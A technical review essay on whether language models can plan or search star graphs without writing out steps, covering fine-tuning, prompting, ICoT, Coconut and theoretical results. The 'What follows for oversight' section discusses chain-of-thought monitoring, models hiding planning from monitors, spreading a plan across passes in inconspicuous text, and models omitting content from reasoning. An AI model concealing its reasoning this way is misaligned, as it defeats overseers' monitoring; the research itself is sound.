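| GPT-4o | 100 | All (0.98) | All but four (0.96) | None |

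The small transformer's success at m = 3 is consistent with the earlier failures. The shallowest stars on which Bachmann and Nagarajan or Frydenlund reported failure had m = 4, where this transformer also does no better than guessing. The larger models succeed at m = 4, as did the three-billion-parameter Llama that Thankaraj and colleagues trained.

Xu and colleagues conclude that scale mostly improves breadth. Qwen 2.5-7B handles stars with ten arms, on which the small transformer fails, but it searches no deeper. GPT-4o solves a star with ten arms of three edges (31 nodes) but fails on one with two arms of six edges (13 nodes), so the size of the graph isn't the obstacle.

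But the comparison doesn't isolate scale. Qwen 3-8B got one step further than Qwen 2.5-7B with almost the same number of parameters and the same number of training stars, so the newer generation of pretraining added a step by itself. Qwen 3-8B also reached the same depth as Qwen 2.5-32B, a model four times its size, though it used five times as many examples.

### Prompting without training

Xu and colleagues also tested models with no training on the task, giving them either instructions alone or instructions and three solved examples of the same size. The instructions forbade any explanation, and GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning switched off. They left out Qwen 2.5-7B because it kept writing out its reasoning anyway. The table gives skill averaged over the five arm counts.

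| Model | Examples in prompt | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 | m = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | None | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Qwen 3-32B | Three | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| GPT-4o | None | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | Three | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

With examples, GPT-5.4 passed the test for latent planning capacity at m = 7 and failed at m = 8. Xu and colleagues put its limit without examples at m = 5, one step beyond GPT-4o's, and they cite this small gain as evidence that scaling doesn't remove the barrier.

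That limit looks too low. At m = 6, GPT-5.4 got 55, 47, 42, 38 and 25 answers right out of 100 with two, three, four, five and ten arms. The scores with five and ten arms are each one answer short of the threshold. Xu and colleagues test each number of arms separately, but the five groups can also be added together. A model guessing among the root's neighbours would get about 138 of the 500 right, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. GPT-5.4 got 207, more than seven standard deviations above that. At m = 7 the total is 167, three standard deviations above guessing, which is suggestive but does not meet the paper's strict standard. At m = 8 it is 134, slightly below chance. So GPT-5.4 has some ability at m = 6 even without examples, and the gap to GPT-4o is at least two steps.

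The prompted models also put their answer inside a pair of tags, so they wrote a few fixed tokens before the node. These tokens give the model extra positions to compute at, although fixed text can't carry an intermediate result. Brinkmann and colleagues found that their transformer used spare positions as working memory, but nobody has checked whether GPT-5.4 does something similar.

### Discovering a strategy and executing it

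The models learn the task in two stages. First they learn to name one of the root's neighbours, which brings accuracy to 1/d. This takes longer with more arms, and the small transformer never completes this stage with ten. In the second stage, accuracy either jumps to nearly 100% or stays at 1/d. In the small transformer's failed runs, the training loss keeps falling while the loss on new stars rises, so the model is memorising its examples. The fine-tuned language models fail only in the second stage.

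A model stuck at 1/d might be too small to hold the search procedure, or it might be large enough but fail to learn it. Xu and colleagues tested larger versions of the small transformer, with up to 32 layers, eight attention heads or vectors of 512 numbers. None of these versions learned m = 4, and some got worse at m = 3. With eight heads, for example, skill fell to 0.75 on three arms and to zero on five.

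Better evidence comes from a method called implicit chain of thought (ICoT), in which the model first learns to write the whole walk from the target back to the first node. Training then deletes the written steps one at a time from the front, until only the first node is left and the model has to do the rest internally. Trained this way, the small transformer reached a skill of 1.00 on two-armed stars with m = 6, twice the depth it had learned from answers alone. A network of this size can therefore take five backward steps in one forward pass.

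With three or more arms, ICoT failed from m = 4 on. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the small model's limited capacity, but the scores fit that explanation poorly. Three arms of four edges have 12 edges in total, the same as two arms of six, which the model solved. Many of the failed models also had the lowest possible skill, such as −0.33 for four arms, which means they got every test item wrong. A model that lacks capacity should still be able to guess a neighbour. These models seem to have lost even that ability, which suggests that the training itself broke down as the written steps were removed. The success at m = 6 may not need a full backward walk, since elimination also works with two arms.

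The pretrained models show the same gap between discovery and execution. Xu and colleagues tested each model at depths from 3 to 10, using the copy trained on the deepest and widest star it had solved. The copies were nearly perfect at every depth up to the one they had trained on, so they hadn't simply learned to take a fixed number of steps. All except Qwen 2.5-7B also beat chance one step deeper. Qwen 3-32B, trained at depth 5, stayed above chance up to depth 8.

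The paper gives two figures for the greatest depth. According to the abstract, the strategy generalises to eight steps, but in the results section GPT-4o performs above chance up to four steps beyond its training depth of five, which would be nine. Eight is the safer figure. GPT-4o could solve some stars with m = 6 after training at m = 5, yet it learned nothing measurable when trained directly at m = 6. Training can therefore produce weights that handle six steps, but training on six-step answers alone did not produce them.

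At the far end of that range, "above chance" means only that some of the strategy carries over to greater depths.

GPT-4o also probably didn't discover much during fine-tuning. It learned five-edge stars from 100 examples, whereas models trained from scratch have failed on four-edge stars with hundreds of thousands or millions. Before fine-tuning, it already had an average skill of 0.22 at m = 4. It seems more likely that pretraining had taught GPT-4o to follow chains of references, and that fine-tuning taught it to apply this ability reliably to stars. In that case, the five-step result reflects both how far an existing skill can be extended and what training can discover.

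### The right arm, the wrong node

At greater depths, several models scored below chance, which a guessing model wouldn't do consistently. Xu and colleagues sorted the wrong answers into three groups: wrong neighbours of the root, nodes further out on the correct arm, and everything else.

Qwen 2.5-7B is the clearest case, with 95% of its errors on the correct arm. Suppose the familiar arm 4 8 2 7 had one more edge, from 7 to a new target, 11. A model that had learned on three-edge arms to take two steps back from the target would go from 11 to 7 to 2, and answer 2 instead of 8. Stopping short in this way explains why Qwen 2.5-7B was the only pretrained model that gained nothing at the next depth.

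All the models made a substantial share of these errors. Xu and colleagues also tested copies that had trained one step beyond their limit and were still guessing, and those copies never produced the pattern. So the errors come from a partly successful search, and they suggest that the search runs backward. A model that searched outward from the root would already have found the first nodes, so it would have little reason to name a node in the middle of an arm.

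More capable models made fewer errors of this kind. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models learn several strategies at once, but they didn't test this. A simpler possibility is that a larger model learns that the answer must be next to the root, and picks one of the root's neighbours when its search fails.

The printed definitions mistakenly compare a node's distance from the target with the number of arms. The three groups only make sense if the comparison is with the depth. If the code had the same mistake, it would count some nodes on wrong arms as being on the right one whenever a star has many arms.

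The other evidence for backward search comes from attention. On stars with three or more arms, the small transformer's last input position attended more to the correct arm than to the others. With four and five arms, the order of attention also fits backward search, with early layers attending to the target and later layers to nodes closer to the root. The failed models had no such pattern.

This covers only three-edge stars, a network with one head per layer, and one position, although other positions could be joining edges at the same time. Xu and colleagues didn't alter the attention to see whether the answer changed, which Brinkmann and colleagues did for binary trees, so the direction of search in the language models is an inference from the models' mistakes.

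### Is it a ceiling?

Depth alone does not explain the models' failures, because results at the same depth also varied with the number of arms, in no consistent direction. At m = 4, Qwen 3-8B failed with two arms but succeeded with three, four, five and ten. At m = 5, Qwen 3-32B succeeded only with four and five arms, while GPT-4o succeeded with every number tested except four.

The size of the reward for solving the task can't explain why Qwen 3-32B failed with ten arms, or why GPT-4o succeeded with three and failed with four. Going from guessing to certainty among d arms lowers the loss by ln d, which is 0.69 for two arms and 2.30 for ten, so one might expect two arms to be harder to learn from.

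Chance is a more likely explanation. The paper gives one score for each combination of depth and number of arms and doesn't report how scores vary across repeated runs. Frydenlund's experiments showed that identical models can learn the star task from one random starting point and fail to learn it from another. A skill of 0.00 may therefore mean only that the model failed on that run. If each run had a one in five chance of succeeding at m = 6, all five of GPT-4o's runs at that depth would still fail about a third of the time.

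Xu and colleagues say more training data might raise the limit, but they think this unlikely because performance drops so suddenly, from perfect to guessing when the depth increases by one step. Limited training data would produce the same sudden drop. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that each extra step multiplies the number of trials needed to find the procedure, so a training set that is ample at one depth can be far too small at the next. The training sets were also small, with 2,000 stars for the 32-billion-parameter models.

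The curriculum results are also evidence against a fixed limit, since Qwen3-0.6B reached a lookahead of 256 and is far smaller than any of the Qwen models here. Its deepest problems had only two chains, so the fairest comparison is with the two-armed stars. Still, a limit like five steps depends on both the model and its training data.

Theory gives firmer limits. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) starts from the fact that a transformer computes each token in one shallow pass, and proves that the best accuracy any such shallow computation can reach on a task also bounds the transformer's accuracy, however it was trained. For tasks with a low bound, any accuracy above it has to come from the content of the written chain. But these bounds don't put the limit for stars near five or seven steps. If a model merges stretches of a route, as Saparov and colleagues' models seem to, the number of steps it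 can search can double with each layer, and large language models have dozens of layers.

The experiments support a narrower claim, that current training methods don't reliably produce a model that can search even five or six steps when the only feedback is a single final answer and all the training examples have the same depth.

### Other tasks and later models

Xu and colleagues see support in studies of a different kind of latent reasoning, combining facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Without writing out their reasoning, the models couldn't combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with a real one. So the difficulty depended on how the model had learned the facts, not only on the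 number of steps.

Pretraining alone seems to develop the ability to search without writing steps down slowly. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the models had to go from one person to another and then to a birth year without writing any intermediate text. Every model was at least 99% accurate when one step was enough. With two steps, most were close to guessing, and only transformers with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%. Even their advantage mostly disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came in between.

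Commercial models do better. A typical question in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* asks which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of these two-step questions correctly without writing anything first, and 34% of three-step questions. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, and did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

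These numbers can't be compared with GPT-5.4's seven steps. Each step on a star graph repeats the same operation, using only information in the prompt. A question about Tesla requires the model to retrieve a different fact from its weights at each step, so three of those steps may well be harder than seven on a star graph.

GPT-5.4 is no longer among the strongest models, and the evidence on its successors comes from mathematics. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before release, reported in December that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. According to test figures published by the Chinese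 news site 凤凰网科技 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026), GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a highest figure of about six minutes for the models tested before it.

The jump from six to 40 minutes of student time doesn't imply a similar jump in search steps on star graphs, because a model may answer a hard problem quickly by recognising its type, or by doing in parallel what a student does in sequence. But it does make it risky to extrapolate from the small difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.4. Xu and colleagues thought the limitation was unlikely to vanish abruptly in the strongest models, but models' ability to solve problems without written steps has since risen sharply, at least in mathematics.

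Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reasoning without a chain of thought improves as the pretrained model gets better at predicting text, and with some changes to the architecture. If that holds, this kind of reasoning will keep improving without anyone aiming for it, because developers pursue better prediction for its own sake.

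### What follows for oversight

Xu and colleagues connect their result to a safety method called chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another model reads an AI system's written reasoning for signs of deception or harmful plans. The method is useful only if the important reasoning is in the text. A model may write out its reasoning because it has to, or only because of a tendency that further training could easily remove.

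They argue that complex plans take many coordinated steps, and that models have to write these steps down because they can neither discover nor carry out that many internally. They also cite Emmons and colleagues, who found that models have trouble evading a monitor when the task requires a chain of thought. On this view, the depth limit gives overseers a safety margin.

Other studies also suggest that language models plan only a short way ahead. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* probed models' internal states while they reasoned in text and found mostly short-range, step-by-step transitions. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Qwen models writing couplets often settled on a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

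However, the gap between discovery and execution weakens the argument. Monitoring depends on how many steps a model can carry out silently, and the models carried out more steps than they could discover. The discovery limit also need not hold in practice, because real training data contain problems of every depth, which is roughly what a curriculum provides. ICoT goes further by deliberately training a model to stop writing its steps.

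Xu and colleagues defend using stars as a lower bound on difficulty. A star has no local cues to help a model avoid the search, and they argue that failure even there is evidence about the limits of learning from final answers alone. But the lack of cues may make stars unusually hard to learn from. Frydenlund's results suggest this, because stars of a single size lack the easier cases from which models learn to search elsewhere. Xu and colleagues concede that denser feedback in tasks such as proving theorems or writing code might partly get around the bottleneck.

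It is also unclear how many steps a harmful plan needs. Deciding to hide a mistake in a report might take two or three. The star test allows a model almost no tokens before its answer, but an AI agent at work produces thousands, with a new forward pass for each. The agent could spread a plan over many passes if the text it writes carries enough of the plan forward, perhaps in a form that a reader wouldn't notice.

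The paper's main text says that models may have no choice but to write out complex reasoning if the limitation extends beyond planning, but an appendix drops the condition and calls writing it out "a fundamental necessity". The experiments support only the conditional version. A model that has to write out its reasoning may still have some control over what it writes. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the British tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words.

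## What changes when the model may write out its search?

A model that may write nodes before its answer doesn't have to fit the whole search into one forward pass. On the ten-node star with the answer 4 8 2 7, it can work back from the goal, writing 7, then 2, then 8. Each written node becomes part of the input, so each pass only has to look up one edge. A walk of twenty steps takes twenty such passes, and the number of layers no longer limits the walk's length. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models learned reversed answers easily for the same reason.

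As a control for their depth tests, Xu and colleagues trained the four Qwen models and their small transformer to write the walk from the target back to the first node, on stars with three to six or 20 edges per arm. All four Qwen models converged within about 20 training updates, with an average skill of at least 0.99 at every depth. At the reported batch sizes, 20 updates cover about 640 stars for the smaller Qwen models and 160 for the larger ones. When the same models had to name the first node immediately, each did no better than guessing at some depth between four and six edges, even after training on thousands of stars.

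Xu and colleagues conclude that the task is easy and that the difficulty lies in discovering the strategy. But the control gives the model the correct node at every step of training, a separate forward pass for each step, and a description of the backtracking method in the prompt. The result doesn't show which of these is missing in a model that doesn't write out its search.

The small transformer solved most stars this way but got every answer wrong on three sizes: ten arms of four edges, ten arms of 20 edges and five arms of six edges. Xu and colleagues blame its limited capacity. But the same kind of network solved ten arms of six edges, a star twice as large as the five-armed one it failed on, so unlucky training runs seem at least as likely an explanation.

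A closer test of discovery is whether a model that has learned the method can stop writing it out. ICoT shortens the training answer in stages, for the example star from 7 2 8 to 2 8 and finally to 8. With it, the small transformer reached m = 6 on stars with two arms. At m = 7 it got every answer wrong, although picking one of the root's two neighbours at random would have been right half the time. Training therefore seems to have broken down there, as it did with more arms.

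### Writing the route backward, then forward

In the control, the model stops at the first node. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) required a single-layer transformer to write the whole route from root to target. Brinkmann and colleagues' transformer used six layers to search binary trees. The single-layer model can manage with one because it first writes the route from the target up to the root, then writes it again in reverse.

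Each edge enters the model as one item holding a parent and a child, so the model doesn't have to join the two labels itself. Every item also carries a stage mark, which is "forward" for the edges in the list and "backward" for the target in the question.

The layer has two attention heads with different jobs. The route head looks for an item whose second label is the current node, swaps the item's two labels and writes the result. The stage head writes "backward" until the current node is the root, and "forward" from then on. On the ten-node star, they produce six items:

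| Step | Item the route head finds | Where it finds it | Item written | Stage mark written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 7 | Edge list | 7 2 | Backward |
| 2 | 8 2 | Edge list | 2 8 | Backward |
| 3 | 4 8 | Edge list | 8 4 | Backward |
| 4 | 8 4 | Its own output | 4 8 | Forward |
| 5 | 2 8 | Its own output | 8 2 | Forward |
| 6 | 7 2 | Its own output | 2 7 | Forward |

The same lookup works in both directions because the stage mark switches the route head's attention from the edge list to the model's own output. Each node has only one parent in the edge list, and only one child in the output because the model has written down a single route. The other edges that leave node 4 therefore no longer compete with 4 8.

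Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds this solution, under several simplifying assumptions:

- The training trees are perfect binary trees of one fixed depth, with random labels from a fixed set.
- The vectors that stand for different labels are orthogonal, so no two labels resemble each other.
- Training adjusts only parts of the attention weights, starting from zero, and leaves the rest of the layer fixed.
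- Training averages over all possible trees at every update, and supplies the correct earlier steps and stage marks.

For the two-stage task, the trees must also be large and the learning rate small. The number of updates needed to bring the error down to ε then grows roughly as

(S / η) × (m / ε)^(3/2),

where S is the number of labels, m the depth of the tree and η the learning rate. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument about feedback on the first node alone, each extra step multiplies the number of trials. Here the only such growth comes from the tree itself, which doubles in size with each level and needs enough labels for all its nodes.

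The guarantee covers unseen trees of any shape and route length, provided their labels come from the same set. With enough training, the error on such a tree approaches zero, even though the model now reads its own earlier output instead of the correct steps. Larger trees and longer routes may need more training. In a small experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a model on 15-node trees and tested it on 1,024 random trees whose nodes had up to three children. The error also fell toward zero on these trees.

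### Learning what to write from the final answer alone

Yang and colleagues' model receives a complete written solution for every training tree. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a model can write any text and is rewarded only if its final answer is right. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied when this training produces a step-by-step search.

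The model receives the edges of two separate chains of n nodes each, and a start node on one of them. It must name the last node of the chain containing the start node. It may write other nodes first, and the attempt ends when it writes the last node of either chain. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this task for every chain length when it has to answer immediately.

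A model that wanders back and forth along the correct chain until it reaches the end earns the same full reward as one that follows the chain directly. Ran-Milo and colleagues still prove that training leads a simplified one-layer transformer to follow the chain directly, if a share c of the training questions start within a fixed distance of the end. The training time needed to make each step correct with probability 1 − ε grows no faster than n²/(cε²). If every question starts at a distance from the end proportional to n, training barely changes the model's behaviour for a time that grows exponentially with n.

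An untrained model sometimes jumps to an unrelated node, and after a jump it is equally likely to finish on either chain. Suppose it jumps on one step in five and otherwise moves forward. From three steps away, it reaches the end without a jump about half the time, so the reward carries information about forward steps. From 30 steps away, it does so only about once in 800 attempts, so almost all the rewards are as random as a coin toss, whatever the model does.

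The proof assumes that the model is already more likely to step forward than backward, so training strengthens a weak skill instead of creating one. It also assumes that the training questions are either very easy or very hard, though learning also succeeded in experiments with questions of intermediate difficulty.

Ran-Milo and colleagues found a similar effect in language models trained to solve systems of arithmetic equations, where one variable can depend on several others. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the hardest level.

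| Difficulty of training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, tested at level 15 | Model pretrained on worked solutions, tested at level 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest level only | 52.9 | 43.2 |
| All levels up to the hardest | 96.2 | 84.8 |
| Easier levels only (up to 10 and 17) | 91.6 | 78.7 |

Including easy problems raised accuracy substantially even when the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems were held fixed, so the benefit didn't come just from variety. Training only on very easy problems failed, however. Frydenlund's models, which did not write out their search, also needed easier cases to learn, so letting a model write out its search doesn't remove that requirement.

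When the relevant equations formed a single chain, in 98 of 100 correct solutions the model traced the chain back from the requested variable and then calculated forward. Yang and colleagues had to supply these same two stages in their training data.

### Passing on a vector instead of a word

A written node commits the model to one branch, even if several still look promising. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that avoids this choice. It feeds the last layer's output vector back as the next input without converting it to a token. Training begins with ordinary written steps and replaces them with vectors in stages, starting with the first.

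Coconut was tested with GPT-2 on ProsQA, a set of questions about invented concepts linked in a directed graph. The model has to decide which of two concepts applies to an individual, and the right one can be up to six steps away in the graph. *The Illusion of Superposition* (2026), which retrains Coconut on ProsQA, reports that the set has 17,886 training questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent on ProsQA and on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems.

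| Training method | ProsQA | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 76.7 | 16.5 |
| Written chain of thought | 77.5 | 42.9 |
| Coconut | 97.0 | 34.1 |
| Coconut without the stages | 76.1 | 14.4 |
| Same stages, with pause tokens instead of vectors | 96.6 | 24.1 |
| Same stages, with nothing in place of the deleted steps | 95.5 | 21.6 |
| ICoT | 98.2 | 30.0 |

Coconut beats a written chain of thought by almost 20 points on ProsQA, and nearly all of the gain comes from gradually removing the written steps during training. Models trained in the same stages did almost as well with Coconut's vectors replaced by identical pause tokens or removed entirely, and ICoT did slightly better than Coconut. On GSM8k the vectors do help, but less than a written chain of thought does.

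The order of the written steps probably explains why writing helped so little on ProsQA. The chain starts at the individual and moves toward the answer, so its first step requires lookahead, like the first node of a star. In one example, the model had four concepts to choose from at that step. Models that took a wrong branch often invented a connection or finished at the wrong concept. The comparison doesn't include a chain written backward from the answer.

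Hao and colleagues also argue that the vectors hold several branches at once. In the same example, when they made the model continue in words after one vector, its most likely next concept was "lempus", with a probability of 0.33. After two vectors, it was "rorpus", with a probability of 0.87. "Rorpus" lies below a different concept, so the first vector had not limited the model to the "lempus" branch. This is weak evidence for a parallel search, since *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* found similar signs in comparison models without the proposed mechanism.

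Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, worked out how such a search could operate. In their construction, the vector after c steps is

t_c = (1/√|V_c|) × Σ u_v, summed over all nodes v in V_c,

where V_c is the set of nodes reachable from the start in at most c steps, and u_v is the vector for node v. At each step, attention selects every edge that leaves the set and adds the node at its other end.

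In a graph with edges 8→4, 8→3, 4→1, 3→6 and 2→3, the set of nodes reached from node 8 grows from {8} to {8, 4, 3}, then to {8, 4, 3, 1, 6}. If the question is which of nodes 6 and 2 is reachable, the final vector has an overlap of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with node 6 and none with node 2.

A two-layer transformer that passes vectors between steps, instead of written tokens, needs only D steps to determine whether one node is reachable from another, where D is the longest distance between two nodes. The best known method for written tokens with a fixed number of layers takes on the order of n² steps for n nodes, though nobody has proved that so many are necessary. The vectors must grow with the number of possible labels. The construction also tests only reachability, so it wouldn't solve the star task without changes. Every leaf of a star is reachable from the root, and the vector doesn't record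 which first node led to which leaf.

In experiments on ProsQA questions of three or four steps, a two-layer Coconut model had almost perfect accuracy. A two-layer model with a written chain of thought scored about 75%, and a 12-layer one 83%, where guessing gives 50%. Coconut's vectors were closer to reachable nodes than to others, and closest to those the search had just reached. This fits the theory, but Zhu and colleagues compared Coconut's accuracy only with that of models that wrote out their reasoning or used none. Pause tokens or ICoT might have matched Coconut here too.

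### Searching a tree that the model cannot see

All these tasks give the model the whole graph in advance. In Kim, Zeng and colleagues' *Transformers in the Dark* (2026), the model starts with only the root. At each turn it picks any revealed node that it has not yet visited. The environment then reveals that node's children and a noisy estimate of the node's value, for example the average reward from a few random walks down from it. Only a few leaves carry a reward, and the model has a limited number of turns to find the best one.

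Backward chaining is impossible here, because the model isn't given the location of the best leaf or the edges that lead to it. The estimates provide some information about what lies further down, but they can be misleading. The model therefore has to explore as well as look ahead. It must keep track of which nodes remain open and choose whether to go deeper where the estimates look good or try a less explored branch. In one test, the trees had 126 nodes below the root and eight rewarded leaves, and the model had 50 turns.

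Kim and colleagues proved that transformers with three to 12 layers can carry out several standard search algorithms exactly, though the proof doesn't show that training would produce such transformers. They then trained eight-layer transformers on records of those algorithms' searches. On new trees, the transformers scored about as well as the algorithms they imitated. For algorithms that choose a node by walking down from the root, however, the probabilities of the transformers' individual choices clearly differed from the algorithms', so the transformers had not fully copied the procedure.

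Pretrained models did worse. Qwen3-8B was about as good as picking open nodes at random, and worse with its reasoning mode on. Fine-tuning on search records raised its success rate from 26.2% to 50.0% on a related task, finding a path from one academic paper to another. The reported figures and error margins are consistent with a test of 42 problems, with 11 solved before fine-tuning and 21 after, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

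In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model can learn to explore from reward alone. Their agent moves through a hidden tree in which every node has either k children or none. It can go down to a child or up to the parent. At each node it sees only the node's label and whether the node is a fork, a wrong leaf or the goal. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, and the attempt ends if it repeats a move at the same node.

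The solution is a depth-first search that uses two attention heads. One head looks up which moves the agent has already tried at the current node and suppresses them. The other favours going up at a wrong leaf and going down at a fork. When the agent has tried every child of a node, the suppression outweighs the preference for going down, so the agent goes up.

Yang and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer learns this in two stages. After training on trees of depth 1, it almost always finds the goal in them, but its success rate on trees of depth l is at most on the order of 1/k^(l−1). It hasn't learned to leave a fork whose children have all failed, because in a tree of depth 1 the goal is always among the root's children. It learns this step by training on trees of depth 2, and then succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε on any tree of this kind up to a chosen maximum depth.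 The bound on training time grows exponentially with that maximum, although the transformer never trains on a tree deeper than 2.

When some branches are more likely than others to contain the goal, rewarding only success doesn't teach the agent to try those branches first, because any complete search eventually finds the goal. If the reward shrinks with every move, the best policy is to try branches in order from most to least likely. In simulations with three branches at each fork and a reward that shrank by 10% per move, the agent learned this order.

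## Do these tasks measure planning?

The main argument that the star task measures planning is that a model can't pick the correct first node in a star graph more often than chance unless it somehow links that node to a leaf several edges away, at a distance the researcher sets exactly. The task also fits the minimal definition of planning given earlier. Frydenlund disputes the argument in the 2025 paper, holding that the hard part is piecing an arm together from shuffled edges and that this has little to do with planning.

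### Listing both ends of every arm

The evidence comes from scratchpads, which are nodes the model writes before its answer. Writing the arm backward from the target makes the star trivial to solve, so Frydenlund tried scratchpads that don't reveal the solution. Some list the nodes of the correct arm, in any order or sorted by label. Others list only the first node and the leaf of every arm. The examples below use the ten-node star with arms 4 8 2 7, 4 9 1 3 and 4 5 10 6, and target 7.

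| Scratchpad | Example | Successful runs at m = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes of the correct arm, in any order | 2 7 4 8 | All |
| Nodes of the correct arm, sorted by label | 2 4 7 8 | All |
| Both ends of every arm | 5 6, 8 7, 9 3 | 4 of 80 |

The 80 runs cover stars with two to five arms and four layouts, which differ in which end comes first in a pair and which end determines the order of the pairs. All four successes were on stars with two arms.

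The models learned most of what this scratchpad requires. They listed the correct first nodes, which they could find by looking for edges that start at the root, and the correct leaves, which appear only once in the edge list. They also learned to sort. But they couldn't match first nodes with leaves. With four arms, when a model had correctly written the lowest-numbered first node, it named the matching leaf 25% of the time. Accuracy was 33% for the second pair and 50% for the third, as if the model was guessing among the leaves it hadn't used yet.

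Matching the ends of an arm requires no choice. The only edge that leaves 5 goes to 10, and the only edge that leaves 10 goes to 6. Frydenlund asks whether a problem with such a deterministic solution is a planning problem at all, and concludes that the task is hard because the arm must be reconstructed.

The choice between arms was easy. When the models received the correct pairs, every run wrote the right route at least 95% of the time. For example, if the scratchpad contains 8 7 and the question contains 7, the model reliably starts with 8.

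### Planning or an ingredient of it?

The experiment separates the ability to work out where each possible first step leads from the ability to pick the step that leads to the target. The models couldn't work out where the steps led, but once they had that information, they could pick the right one. So their failure on stars doesn't show that next-token models can't use a distant goal in a decision.

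Whether the missing ability counts as planning depends partly on the definition. It does under the minimal definition, because planning on a star graph consists only of linking the first node to the target. A stricter definition also requires the planner to choose which possibilities to examine, as a chess player does because there are too many to follow. Trees that start out hidden require this choice, but a tree that the model sees in full does not, because the model can trace the path up from the target without reaching a fork.

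The pairing result also doesn't show that reconstruction is hard in itself. Every pair spans a whole arm, so the scratchpad contains none of the shorter links that, on Frydenlund's explanation, models need to learn from. It does contain more links than the ordinary task, since a star with d arms gives the model d − 1 pairs to work out and one more it can get by elimination, but the models still failed. Learning to rebuild an arm seems hard when every example requires the full length. Frydenlund also notes that sorting the pairs introduces new shortcuts, which may have interfered.

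When the scratchpad allows any order, the obvious solution is to list the arm from the target upward. Frydenlund was disappointed that the models never learned to do this. With arms of eight edges, all runs succeeded when there were two arms, 40% of runs did with three, and none did with four or five. However, the training rewarded every order equally, so it did not push the models toward the backward one.

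### Trees in the weights

Noroozizadeh and colleagues had each model memorise a single star instead of giving it a new one in every prompt. The stars had 5,000 arms of four edges, 10,000 arms of five edges, or 10,000 arms of nine edges.

Training mixed two kinds of examples. One kind gave the model a node and trained it to output a neighbour. These examples covered every edge in both directions. The other kind gave it a leaf, followed by a few blank "pause" tokens, and trained it to output the route from the root. Only 75% of the leaves appeared in route examples, and the test used the rest, so the model had been trained on every edge of each test route but not on the whole route.

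With 10,000 arms, a guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. The transformers still learned to name the first node for unseen leaves, with up to 100% accuracy, and Mamba models also succeeded. The pause tokens sped up learning but probably don't explain the success, since Frydenlund reports that similar tokens didn't help when Yin and colleagues tried them on star graphs given in the prompt.

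The models don't appear to walk back from the leaf. A model that learns to do so should master the last nodes of the route before the earlier ones, as GPT-2 large did in teacherless training. Here the models learned the nodes in no particular order. Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain the success by how the network stores the edges, and contrast two possibilities:

lookup table: score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

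geometry: score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

Φ(u) is the vector for node u, and a high score means that v is a likely neighbour of u. In a lookup table, the vectors are arbitrary and the matrix W holds the edges, so getting from a leaf to the first node of its arm takes one lookup per edge. In a geometry, the vectors encode the connections. The trained models had clustered the vectors of nodes on the same arm, so a single comparison replaced the chain of lookups.

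When the researchers froze the node vectors so that no such clusters could form, the models failed to learn the task.

A model can memorise edges without clustering whole arms. Suppose nodes 8, 2 and 7 have the vectors (1,1,0,0), (0,1,1,0) and (0,0,1,1). The score is 1 for the pair 8 and 2 and for the pair 2 and 7, so the model has memorised both edges. But the score for 8 and 7 is 0, even though they share an arm.

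The models clustered the arms even when they were trained only on single edges, without any routes. Those models could then learn to predict first nodes for unseen leaves, but their accuracy soon dropped with further training.

Part of the explanation comes from linear algebra. If A is a matrix with a 1 for every edge, its power A^k counts the walks of k steps between each pair of nodes. The directions with the largest eigenvalues dominate these powers, so vectors that mostly keep those directions carry information about distant connections. Noroozizadeh and colleagues observed that simple two-layer networks favour these directions. The researchers can't explain why deeper models learn a geometry when a lookup table is just as compact and much easier to find. On small graphs, gradient descent found a lookup table in two steps and the geometry in about 100.

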